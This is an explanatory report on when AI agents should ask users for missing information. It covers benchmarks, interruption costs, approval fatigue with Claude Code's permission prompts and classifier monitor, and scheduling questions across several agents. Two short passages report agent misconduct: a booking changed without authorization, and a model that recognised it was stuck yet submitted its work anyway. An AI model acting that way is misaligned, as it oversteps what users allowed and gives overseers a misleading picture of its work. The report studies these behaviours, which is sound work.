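The purchasing agent's deadline is a constraint. Whether the manager wants a recommendation or a placed order is part of the goal.

Each model tried a task three times under each of seven conditions. In one, it had the full instructions from the start, and in another, it never got the missing information. In the other five, a simulated user supplied that information after the model had taken 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the number of actions it needed with full instructions. A typical message was "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agent couldn't ask questions, so the experiment measured how much an answer helps at each point, whether or not the agent would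 have known to ask.

### Why late answers lose value

Gulati and colleagues expected an answer to lose value as the agent does more work that depends on it. Let V(0) be the value of having the information from the start, and C(*t*) the share of the agent's actions up to time *t* that depend on that information. Then

V(*t*) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(*t*)).

Suppose knowing the goal from the start raises an agent's success rate by 40 points. If the agent learns the goal only after basing three quarters of its actions on a guess, the answer can add at most 10 points. An answer about the goal should lose value quickly because the goal affects nearly every action. An answer about a missing input should lose value more slowly, because the input affects only the steps that use it and the agent may find it by looking around.

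The bound assumes that the agent can't undo its work, which is true of sending an email but usually not of writing a program.

The results below are pass@3 scores, the share of cases in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded. A case is one model working on one task.

| Missing information | Cases | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
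| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 18 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 28 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 21 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 24 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 31 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

Pass@3 counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, so it is higher than the success rate of a single run. If the attempts were independent, a pass@3 of 0.78 would correspond to a success rate of about 40% per attempt, and 0.40 to about 16%.

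On MCP-Atlas, agents needed to learn a missing goal almost at once. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, but without guidance all three models in the example produced JSON, a format meant for programs. When they learned 10% of the way through that the user wanted CSV, they produced it from the beginning. When they learned at 50%, two of the three had to discard three to five actions, and at 90% all three had finished in the wrong format. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means the first or second action.

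On MCP-Atlas, the benefit of answers about inputs declined more gradually, but it was smaller to begin with. These answers helped at the 10% mark, and between the 30% and 50% marks they still did better than never answering by about one case in 28.

Late answers helped much more on SWE-Bench Pro. Agents given the goal 70% of the way through scored 0.81, almost as high as when they knew it from the start. If the bound held there, no more than about 5% of the work so far could have depended on the goal, which is hard to believe. The agents more likely rewrote their code. Late constraints helped too. Agents scored 0.68 when they received them 90% of the way through, compared with 0.56 when they never received them.

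This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that an answer of any kind after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The clearest drop below the baseline in the table, for inputs on MCP-Atlas at 90%, is about two cases. On TheAgentCompany, timing made little difference. Agents succeeded in at most 29% of cases even with full instructions, and an answer about the goal didn't help at any point.

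The groups are small, and the drop for MCP-Atlas goals between 10% and 30% is from 14 cases to 9. In Gulati and colleagues' tests, improvements were too large to put down to chance only for goals and constraints, up to 30% of the way through, in tasks where the gap normally caused failure. The evidence for asking about goals early is therefore reasonably good for short tasks, but it doesn't establish a general deadline of 10%.

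Gulati and colleagues argue that the timing depends mostly on the task, citing correlations between different models' results. The rank correlations between models were 0.78 to 0.87 on TheAgentCompany and 0.34 to 0.67 over all three collections. However, these correlations are between the success scores themselves, which would also be correlated if some tasks were hard for every model.

### When models asked without a trigger

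In a second experiment, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide whether to ask. Each model ran 100 sessions on seven incomplete tasks from TheAgentCompany, and a simulated user supplied the missing information if the model asked.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
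| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

The models had no rule or threshold for when to ask, but they were warned in the prompt that the task might lack critical information and instructed to ask for it. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The paper calls GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, which is an odd label because every task had something missing and the model asked in only about half of its sessions.

GPT-5.2 asked almost four times as many questions as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but completed the task in 3% of its sessions, compared with 11% for Claude. GPT-5.2's questions may have been worse, or it may have been worse at the tasks themselves.

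These sessions used TheAgentCompany, where the timing of an answer hardly mattered, so they don't show that late questions caused the failures. On MCP-Atlas, a first question near the middle would come far too late if the goal was missing. All three companies have since released newer models, which may ask at different times.

### What a question at the start can catch

These results favour a fixed question about the goal at the start of a task. A trigger based on signs of trouble will catch a missing goal too late, because an agent with the wrong goal can work smoothly until it delivers the wrong thing. Confidence is also a weak signal in the middle of many tasks. An agent that always begins by asking "What should the finished result look like, and who will use it?" interrupts the user once and could have avoided the spreadsheet mistake. Asking at the start matters even more if the user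 takes an hour to reply.

But a question at the start can't cover gaps that nobody has noticed yet. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks built around such gaps, half in software and half in writing database queries. Each task has three to five gaps, and the agent must resolve all of them to succeed. In one task, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" in motor races without being told how quick a stop must be. In another, two instructions contradict each other.

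Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps in the database tasks when it had only the written instructions and the option to ask, and 61% when it could also explore the database. The difference was smallest for contradictions, which often appear in the instructions. Trinh and colleagues deliberately chose gaps that emerge during the work, so the figures are weak evidence of how common such gaps are in ordinary tasks.

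An agent could reasonably ask about the goal at the start and about other gaps as it finds them, though it would still have to recognise those gaps.

### How well models recognise what they lack

HiL-Bench gives the agent a tool for asking a simulated person questions. Another language model compares each question with a list of the gaps, and returns the missing information only if the question is about one of them. The main score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions that are about a real gap) and recall (the share of gaps the agent resolves). An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%.

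The success rates again count a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model and type of task | Success with full information | Success when it must ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
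| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |

Success is so low partly because an agent fails the task if it misses even one gap. An agent with an independent 60% chance of finding each of four gaps finds all four only 13% of the time. Trinh and colleagues also selected tasks that models could almost never solve by guessing, so a missed question lowers success less in everyday work, where the agent's guess is sometimes right, than it does in the table.

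The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing and carried on with a wrong belief. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often, but in 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues attributed to poor alignment with the task, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. A rule outside the model that forces a question whenever this acknowledgement appears might fix that. A more accurate confidence signal wouldn't, because the agent had already recognized that it was stuck and didn't act on it.

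Newer models do much better. Scale Labs, which runs the benchmark, lists scores of 79.7 for Muse Wonder 1.0, 66.9 for MuseSpark 1.3 and 65.3 for GPT 6 Astra. None of the four models in the original paper exceeded 57.5% on Ask-F1 or 39.3% on success for either type of task.

### A separate agent to notice the gaps

A coding agent may overlook missing information while it is fixing a fault. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) therefore split the work between one agent that edits the code and another that looks for missing information. They tested the pair on a version of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, with details removed from the descriptions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions.

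*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article about the revised study, reports that the agent solved 70.4% of tasks with complete descriptions and 54.8% with incomplete ones when it couldn't ask questions. The pair recovered nearly all of that loss. It asked on 68.8% of tasks, and those were the ones that needed help. It solved 66% of them, whereas the figures imply that the agent that couldn't ask solved about 44%. On the remaining tasks, the pair solved 76.9% and the agent that couldn't ask solved 77.6%, so the pair lost almost nothing by not asking.

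With another model, Kimi K2.6, the pair also solved 69.4% of tasks, but it asked for help on 87% of all tasks and used 8.7 questions each time, compared with 3.1 for Claude. Averaged over all tasks, that is about 7.6 questions per task with Kimi and 2.1 with Claude. A designer could therefore cut the number of questions users face by more than two thirds by choosing Claude.

The two-agent system also asked sooner than the single agent. With Claude, it asked 42% of its questions early in the task and 43% in the middle, whereas the single agent asked 44% of its questions late. The earlier questions may explain some of the improvement, but the systems differed in other ways, and Edwards and Schuster didn't vary the timing separately.

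The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked in only 23% of sessions in the experiment by Gulati and colleagues. The tasks were different too, but the contrast suggests that how often an agent asks depends as much on the surrounding system as on the model.

More human involvement doesn't always improve results. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied how large a part a human played in tasks such as changing a flight booking. In one example, the agent had to move a customer to the cheapest economy flights. Working alone, it kept the original business cabin and changed the booking without authorization. Working as an equal partner with the human, it asked about the cabin and got it right. When the human led, the result was also right, but the conversation took 50% more turns. Across the benchmark, equal partnership led to success on up to 65.4% of the tasks the agent had failed alone,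 while giving the human a still larger role brought smaller gains and sometimes losses.

### Checking whether the answer would change the program

Edwards and Schuster's two-agent method did less well in a later test. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones. For each incomplete task, the benchmark lists the questions an agent ought to ask. An agent could ask up to five questions before writing its program. With four models, including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, agents using the two-agent method asked between 17% and 33% of the listed questions. GPT-5.5 with a plain prompt asked 15%, though 59% of the questions it asked were on the list.

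Fang and colleagues' own method, CONTRA, applies the idea behind the value of information to each possible question:

1. The model lists as many questions as it can, with two plausible answers to each.
2. It discards questions that are irrelevant or that the instructions already answer.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other.
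4. It runs all six programs on at least seven shared inputs.
5. It keeps the question if, on some input, at least two programs in each group agree with each other but the two groups give different results.
6. After each reply from the user, it checks which questions are still worth asking.

Suppose the instructions don't say whether a list of names should treat "Smith" and "smith" as the same. If one group of programs returns five names and the other returns six, the answer matters. If the results are identical on every input tested, the method drops the question, although other inputs might have shown a difference. Requiring two programs to agree reduces the chance that an ordinary bug will be mistaken for a different reading of the instructions.

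With GPT-5.5, CONTRA asked 37% of the listed questions, and half of its questions were on the list. Averaged over the four models, its F1 was 41%, compared with 27% for Edwards and Schuster's method. In a test with GPT-5-mini, leaving out the comparison of programs raised recall from 35% to 39% but lowered precision from 36% to 28%. With the comparison, then, CONTRA asks fewer needless questions but misses a few more of the listed ones. The comparison also requires the model to write six programs for every question it considers.

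The scoring counts any question not on the list as needless, even if a user would have welcomed it. CONTRA still missed more than half of the listed questions with every model.

### Training agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions. It gained 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it received another reward equal to the share of gaps it had found.

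These numbers set a confidence threshold for questions. If a task has four gaps, finding one adds 0.25 to the final reward, so a useful question is worth 0.55 in total. If *q* is the probability that a question is useful, asking pays when

0.55*q* > 0.1 × (1 − *q*),

which means when *q* is above about 0.15. The model therefore learns that a question with a one-in-five chance of being useful is worth asking. If the penalty were 0.5, the threshold would be about 0.48. The designer's choice of penalty thus becomes part of the model's habits.

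After training on 120 tasks, the model had better precision and recall on 30 new ones and solved more of them. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something more general than typical database questions. The test sets were small, and the simulated person knew the answer to every question about a real gap.

Users can't answer every question an agent might ask. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, point out that a user can describe an error message but probably can't say what state a program's internal cache was in. They trained a small model with 8 billion parameters to ask questions that were likely to matter and that users could answer, and a separate coding agent then did the repair. The agent solved 36.8% of tasks with incomplete descriptions whether the questions came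 from the small model or GPT-5, but the small model asked an average of 3.0 questions and GPT-5 asked 5.1. GPT-5 also played the user and had the complete description, so the result still needs to be tested with people.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested which questions mattered by hiding different kinds of information and measuring how strongly each was associated with success. Error messages had the strongest association, followed by details of how to make the repair. The program's expected behaviour, which is close to a goal, ranked lower, though the differences were within the margin of error. A good first question for a software repair may therefore be "What error did you see?" rather than "What do you want?"

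### How often Claude Code asks

The best data on agents' questions outside experiments come from Anthropic's study of its coding agent. According to figures published by Cosmic, a software company, Claude stopped to ask for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, more than twice as often as users interrupted it (7.1%).

Not all of Claude's stops are requests for missing facts. It sorted the reasons itself, from a sample of 500,000 turns:

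| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Requests for access would have been hard to avoid, since the agent can't continue without it. Questions about which approach to take are harder to judge. Some may have prevented hours of wasted work, but for others the user might have been happy with either option. Anthropic didn't measure how often the answers changed the result, so its data don't show which requests were useful.

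In 32% of interruptions, the user stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction. Claude might have avoided some of these interruptions by asking first, though a correction can also concern a mistake that no question would have prevented. Interruptions also reflect only the problems that users noticed while Claude was working.

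## What do requests cost the people who answer them?

Each time an agent stops to ask, it takes time and attention from the person who responds, which a count of stops doesn't measure. If the purchasing agent asks for the delivery deadline, the manager may need five seconds to type "four weeks". But the manager also has to notice the message, set aside other work, remember which purchase it concerns, and return to the other work afterwards. The cost of a request, *R* in the rule for asking, includes all of this, and typing the answer may be the smallest part.

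### Leaving work and coming back to it

*Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2007) recorded how 27 Microsoft employees responded to email and instant-message alerts during two weeks of ordinary work. A logging program tracked which windows they used and for how long.

| | Email | Instant messages |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that people turned to within 15 seconds | 41% | 71% |
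| Average delay when they didn't | 7.5 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Average time before they reopened any of the programs they had left | 9.6 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Further time before they resumed the interrupted work | about 16 minutes | 11 to 12 minutes |

After 27% of alerts, people took more than two hours to get back to the window they had been using.

The messages account for only part of that time. People who opened their email because of an alert also read and wrote other messages, at several times their usual rate, and then moved on to other programs. Some of this was useful work they would have done later anyway, so the averages overstate the time lost to a single alert. A few very long absences also raise the averages. Still, participants seemed largely unaware of how long they were away.

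People who put off responding often finished a paragraph first, but they didn't get back to work significantly sooner than people who responded at once. People returned sooner when the window they had left was still mostly visible. A question that appears beside the manager's document may therefore let the manager return to work sooner than one that covers it.

*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) describes an experiment that found a different kind of burden. In it, 48 people, mostly German students, played a human-resources manager and answered three sets of twelve emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes with a question about human resources or something else, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

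| | No interruptions | Questions on the same subject | Questions on another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average number of errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort (1 to 20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

Excluding the time spent on the supervisor's questions, people who were interrupted finished the emails faster and made no more errors, though their replies were slightly shorter. Mark and colleagues suggest that they hurried to make up for the time they expected to lose. A designer who measured only working time and errors would conclude that interruptions help, and would miss the added stress. Each set took only about 20 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether people could keep up that pace all day.

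The two studies are easier to reconcile if people find their place again fairly quickly and lose most of the time by drifting into other things. The students had to answer at once and had no inbox of their own to distract them, whereas the Microsoft employees could choose when to respond and had plenty of distractions.

Mark (2008) observed that office workers who resumed interrupted work on the same day returned to it after 23 minutes and 15 seconds on average. This figure is often quoted as the time people need to recover from an interruption, but it also reflects drifting. The workers had worked in almost two other areas on average before they returned, so most of the time may have gone to other work rather than to regaining concentration.

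### Approving without reading

People can save time on a request by deciding without much thought. The most evidence of this comes from Claude Code's permission prompts, which are action gates. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%.

If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore tested users' attention directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early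 in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

This drop fits *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention because they see too many prompts. But fatigue explains only part of the problem, since testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have cared less than ordinary users because they weren't working on their own code. Command-line prompts are also hard to judge, and someone who clicks "approve" to get on with the job isn't told if that was a mistake.

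Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they want something else, so the 39% isn't a rate of detected errors. It does show that the same people will object when they have a whole approach to judge instead of a single command.

Frequent prompts can also lead people to turn off permission checks. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off all checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

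In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. If it blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again. The classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands in the test, including 800 that the human tester had approved, and allowed six that the tester had refused. In an earlier test on Anthropic employees' real work, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

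Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and it compared auto mode with how people typically respond to prompts. The earlier article reported that the classifier missed 17% of a small set of real overreaching actions, and described auto mode as arguably worse than approving every action *carefully*. The 13.6% suggests that few people stay that careful for long.

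Agents that ask on demand can cause the same problem. In the earlier example of 1,000 purchases with 20 failures, the manager answered 181 requests to prevent 15 failures, assuming the answers were careful. If the manager only had to approve each order, and caught bad orders as rarely as the testers caught dangerous commands, those 181 requests would prevent about two failures. A question such as "What is the delivery deadline?" is less likely to get a careless answer, because the manager can't answer it by clicking "approve".

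### Predicting when a user will step in

An agent could prompt users less often if it knew which steps they would want to check. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, tried to learn this from what users do. Twenty people each completed 20 tasks with an agent that operates a web browser. Half the tasks were assigned, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and participants chose the other half. The agent highlighted each action before taking it, and the user could let it continue, pause it or take over. The 400 recorded sessions form a dataset called CowCorpus.

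On average, the agent worked for 93 seconds on each assigned task and the user for 24. Users also had to watch while the agent worked, so counting only the time they spent acting leaves out about four fifths of the time they gave to the task. They were neutral about whether the agent had saved them time.

Users stepped in to correct mistakes, to add preferences they hadn't mentioned, and to handle parts of web pages that the agent couldn't, such as tests that block automated programs. Guo and colleagues sorted the users into four styles.

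| Style | How often the user stepped in | When | What the user did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | – | – |
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | Usually kept control |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | Sometimes returned control |
| Collaborative | At selected moments | Earlier | Usually returned control |

The researchers chose the number of groups in advance, and the 20 people averaged only five per group, so these styles are a rough guide.

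They then trained language models to predict at each step whether the user would intervene. They left out the hands-off users, who had no interventions to learn from. The test covered 251 steps, and users had intervened at 37 of them. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Rule or model | Interventions predicted | False alarms | Steps classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
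| Never ask | 0 of 37 | 0 | 85% |
| Ask at every step | 37 of 37 | 214 | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no special training | 16 of 37 | 59 | 68% |
| Gemma 27B, trained on CowCorpus | 8 of 37 | 8 | 85% |

The paper reports that training improved accuracy by 61 to 63 percentage points, partly because the untrained models started very low. Untrained Gemma asked on most steps, so it was right only 24% of the time. After training, it was right exactly as often as a rule that never asks. The trained Gemma raised far fewer false alarms than Gemini, but missed 29 of the 37 interventions.

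Even so, users liked an agent that asked only when a trained model expected them to step in. Sixteen people rated it on six questions about effort, control and speed, and their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than those for the original agent. Only four of them had used the original agent, so most of the comparison is between different groups of people. Users also no longer had to watch the agent constantly. An agent that paused at random, or after every fifth step, might have produced some of the same improvement, but the study didn't test one.

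The model predicts whether the user will want to intervene, which can differ from whether the agent is wrong. It can spare people interruptions they wouldn't want, but it also learns from the errors they overlook. Suppose the purchasing agent puts the ten-week supplier at the top of its list and the manager doesn't notice. The record then contains no intervention at that step, and a model trained on it learns to carry on in such cases. A manager may also take over out of habit when the agent is doing well.

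### Several agents and one person

When one person supervises several agents, a question from one takes up that person's time and delays the other agents. Wang and colleagues give the example of two coding agents that stop at the same time. One asks which time zone defines a business day, and the other asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The person has to answer one question first, while the other agent waits.

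Their model divides time into periods. Each agent has one task, for which it lacks one piece of information, and it may also have work that doesn't depend on that information. In each period it can do one of three things:

- search existing records for the missing information
- do some of its other work
- wait.

It can also send the person a question at the start of a period and then continue to work or search. If a search succeeds before the person replies, it withdraws the question. The person is available in each period with probability *a*, and can answer one question in that period. The aim is to minimize the expected value of

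Σ<sub>tasks</sub> (*w* × periods until the task is finished + *s* × searches + *n* × notifications) + *h* × answers,

where *w* is the cost of one period's delay, *s* the cost of a search, *n* the cost of notifying the person and *h* the cost of an answer. Separating *n* from *h* matters because a withdrawn question has already interrupted someone, even though nobody had to answer it.

#### How long one agent should search first

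In this example, a single agent has finished its other work, and the person it can ask is available half the time. Each period of delay and each answer carries a penalty of 1, and each search a penalty of 0.1. There is a 60% chance that the records contain the missing information, and if they do, each search finds it half the time. The first search therefore has a 0.3 probability of success. If it fails, the records are less likely to contain the information, so the next search's probability of success falls to 0.15/0.70, or about 0.21. After four failures, it is about 0.04.

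If the agent asks at once, its expected total cost is *n* + 2.48. The 2.48 covers the delay, the answer and any searches it makes while the person is away. If it searches first, it incurs 1.1 for the delay and the search. There is then a 70% chance that it must ask after all, with 2.66 still to come after the notification. The total is

1.1 + 0.7 × (*n* + 2.66) ≈ 2.96 + 0.7*n*.

The two totals are equal when *n* is about 1.60. Below that, the agent should ask at once. Repeating the comparison after each failed search gives the other limits.

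| Cost of notifying the person | Failed searches before asking |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.60 | 0 |
| 1.60 to 3.06 | 1 |
| 3.06 to 5.96 | 2 |
| 5.96 to 11.72 | 3 |
| 11.72 to 23.00 | 4 |

The agent should ask immediately if a notification costs 1.5, after one failed search if it costs 3, and after three failed searches if it costs 8.

After asking, the agent should keep searching while the person is away. Each search costs 0.1, and a successful one would save 3, made up of 1 for the answer and 2 for the average wait of two periods. Searching is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance of success is above one in thirty, which it is until the fifth failure.

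The interruption studies show how hard it is to choose *n*. Suppose a period lasts five minutes, and a minute of the manager's time matters as much as a minute's delay to the purchase. If each notification led to the 20 to 25 minutes of diversion and recovery that Iqbal and Horvitz measured, *n* would be 4 to 5, and the agent should search twice before asking. If the manager could read the message and return to work in 30 seconds, *n* would be 0.1, and the agent should ask at once.

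#### Why other work can make it right to ask sooner

An agent with other work to do can be right to ask sooner than one with none. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a delay, a notification and an answer each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and the person is available half the time. The records have a 50% chance of holding the information, and one search shows whether they do. The model gives these expected total costs.

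| Other work left | Search first | Ask at once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 | Search first |
| One period's worth | 3.60 | 3.55 | Ask at once |

An agent with nothing else to do can search during a period it would otherwise spend waiting. If the agent has other work, searching first delays that work by one period, whereas the person can answer a question while the agent works. The other work therefore adds 0.50 to the cost of searching first but only 0.25 to the cost of asking at once.

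In this example, the reversal happens only if the chance that the records hold the information is between 42% and 52.5%, but the effect on people is more general. When the researchers allowed repeated searches and more work, an extra period's work raised the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings they tested. One agent may therefore ask more than another just because it has more to do in the meantime.

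#### Why the order of questions depends on every agent

A simple way to manage a queue is to score each question by urgency and have the person answer the highest-scoring one first. Wang and colleagues show that no score based only on an agent's own task always gives the best order. Their example has three agents with no other work and a person who is always available. One search settles whether the records contain the answer, and notifications, answers and searches use few resources.

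| Agent | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that a search succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

While the person answers one agent, any other that might find its answer searches. The lowest possible expected costs are then as follows.

| Agents waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 | 7.86 |

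With only A and B, the person should answer A, though the choice is close. If the person answers A, there is a 90% chance that B's search fails and B needs another period, which adds 0.99 to the expected cost. If the person answers B, there is only a 25% chance that A's search fails, but this adds 1.03 to the expected cost because delays to A add so much to it.

C can't find its answer in the records, so it will always need the person. If the person answers A first, both B and C are still waiting 90% of the time, and one of them has to wait another period. If the person answers B first, A finds its own answer 75% of the time and only C is left. The person should now answer B first, although nothing about A or B has changed. A fixed score can't rank A above B when C is absent and below B when C is present.

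### Putting a price on shared attention

Finding the best plan for many agents is impractical, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially. The Pairwise Coordination Policy, developed by Wang and colleagues, looks at the agents two at a time. If V<sub>*i*</sub> is the lowest expected cost of task *i* when its agent has a person to itself, and V<sub>*ij*</sub> is the lowest cost of tasks *i* and *j* when they share one, the price of sharing is

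Δ<sub>*ij*</sub> = V<sub>*ij*</sub> − V<sub>*i*</sub> − V<sub>*j*</sub>.

Suppose the person is available half the time, and two agents cannot continue without an answer. Each period of delay adds a penalty of 4 for one agent and 1 for the other. The person should answer the agent with the higher penalty first. The other agent then waits two extra periods on average, which adds a penalty of 2 for the pair. The policy estimates the whole group's future penalty by adding up the penalties for the single tasks and the added penalties for all pairs. In each period it chooses the combination of searching, working, asking and answering with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future penalties.

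The researchers tested it on 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, small enough to calculate the true optimum. They compared it with a policy under which each agent acts as if it had the person to itself, and with three simple rules:

- **Always ask:** agents never search, and the most urgent question goes first.
- **Ask in random order:** agents never search, and the next question is chosen at random.
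- **Search once, then ask:** each agent finishes its other work, searches once and asks if that fails.

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Average saving from the pairwise policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | – |
| Each agent for itself | 1.24% | 1.1% |
| Always ask | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Ask in random order | 58.8% | 30.6% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 28.7% |

In groups this small, agents that ignored one another did almost as well as those that coordinated, so most of the savings came from weighing the costs properly for each agent. Coordination mattered more in larger groups. In a separate set of simulations, it saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48, compared with no coordination. Agents that ignored one another asked too often and searched too little because they didn't consider that leaving the person free would help the others.

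The pairwise policy needs estimates of how often the person is available and how likely searches are to succeed. With moderately wrong estimates, it performed within 0.74% of the optimum on average, but 10.3% worse than the optimum in the worst case. When the availability estimate was too low, agents that ignored one another did slightly better than agents using the policy.

#### A test with language models

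In a case study, language-model agents carried out the supplier task, four purchases at a time, while a script played the manager. Each search returned six documents, most or all of them decoys such as old drafts and the requirements of other purchases. The table shows the average total cost across ten groups of purchases in each setting.

| Manager available | Cost of a search | Pairwise policy | Each agent for itself | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
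|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The bottom row shows most clearly why coordination can help. A first search has a 24% chance of success. If it succeeds, an agent with no other work avoids the cost of an answer (0.5) and of an average wait of four periods (4). The search is therefore worth 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08 to that agent, less than the 1.5 it costs, so an agent acting for itself never searches. But a successful search also shortens the queue for the other three agents. The pairwise policy includes that benefit in its calculation. Its agents made 3.6 searches per group and asked 3.0 questions instead of 4.0.

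Costs varied a great deal depending on when the manager was available, so ten groups give only a rough estimate of the saving. The agents also made no mistakes in reading quotes, calculating costs, recognizing useful documents or choosing suppliers. The case study therefore tests the coordination of questions and doesn't show what happens when an agent misreads a document or doesn't detect that something is missing.

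The scripted manager was also an ideal helper. It always answered correctly, and each notification carried the same 0.1 penalty however many had come before it. The Claude Code experiment suggests that real people become less careful as prompts accumulate. If so, each question delays the answers other agents receive and may also make those answers worse, an effect the pairwise price leaves out.

In all the rules compared, agents send questions when they need information. The rules differ only in how much the agents search and whose question goes first. The savings of 18% to 31% are therefore relative to cruder ways of asking on demand, not to a fixed schedule. The model can't represent a manager who answers several waiting questions together at set times, because it allows only one answer per period and makes the manager's availability random.

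## How good can a fixed schedule be made?

A machine can't report a hidden fault, so engineers have to decide in advance when to inspect it. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) cites research dating back to 1964 on where to place inspections. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* defines the best schedule as the one that minimizes the sum of checking costs and expected losses from undetected failures.

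The same calculation works for an agent. Suppose a person checks its work every *k* steps, a check costs *R*, and the agent makes a mistake at any given step with a small probability *ε*. Each step it takes between a mistake and the next check wastes 1 unit. According to *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, a failure goes unnoticed for half the time between checks on average, so a mistake wastes about *k*/2 steps. The cost per step is then roughly

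*R*/*k* + *ε* × *k*/2,

which is lowest when *k* = √(2*R*/*ε*). If a check costs 2 and the agent makes one mistake per 100 steps, the best interval is 20 steps.

| Steps between checks | Checking, per 100 steps | Wasted work, per 100 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 2.5 | 42.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 40 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 80 | 2.5 | 40 | 42.5 |

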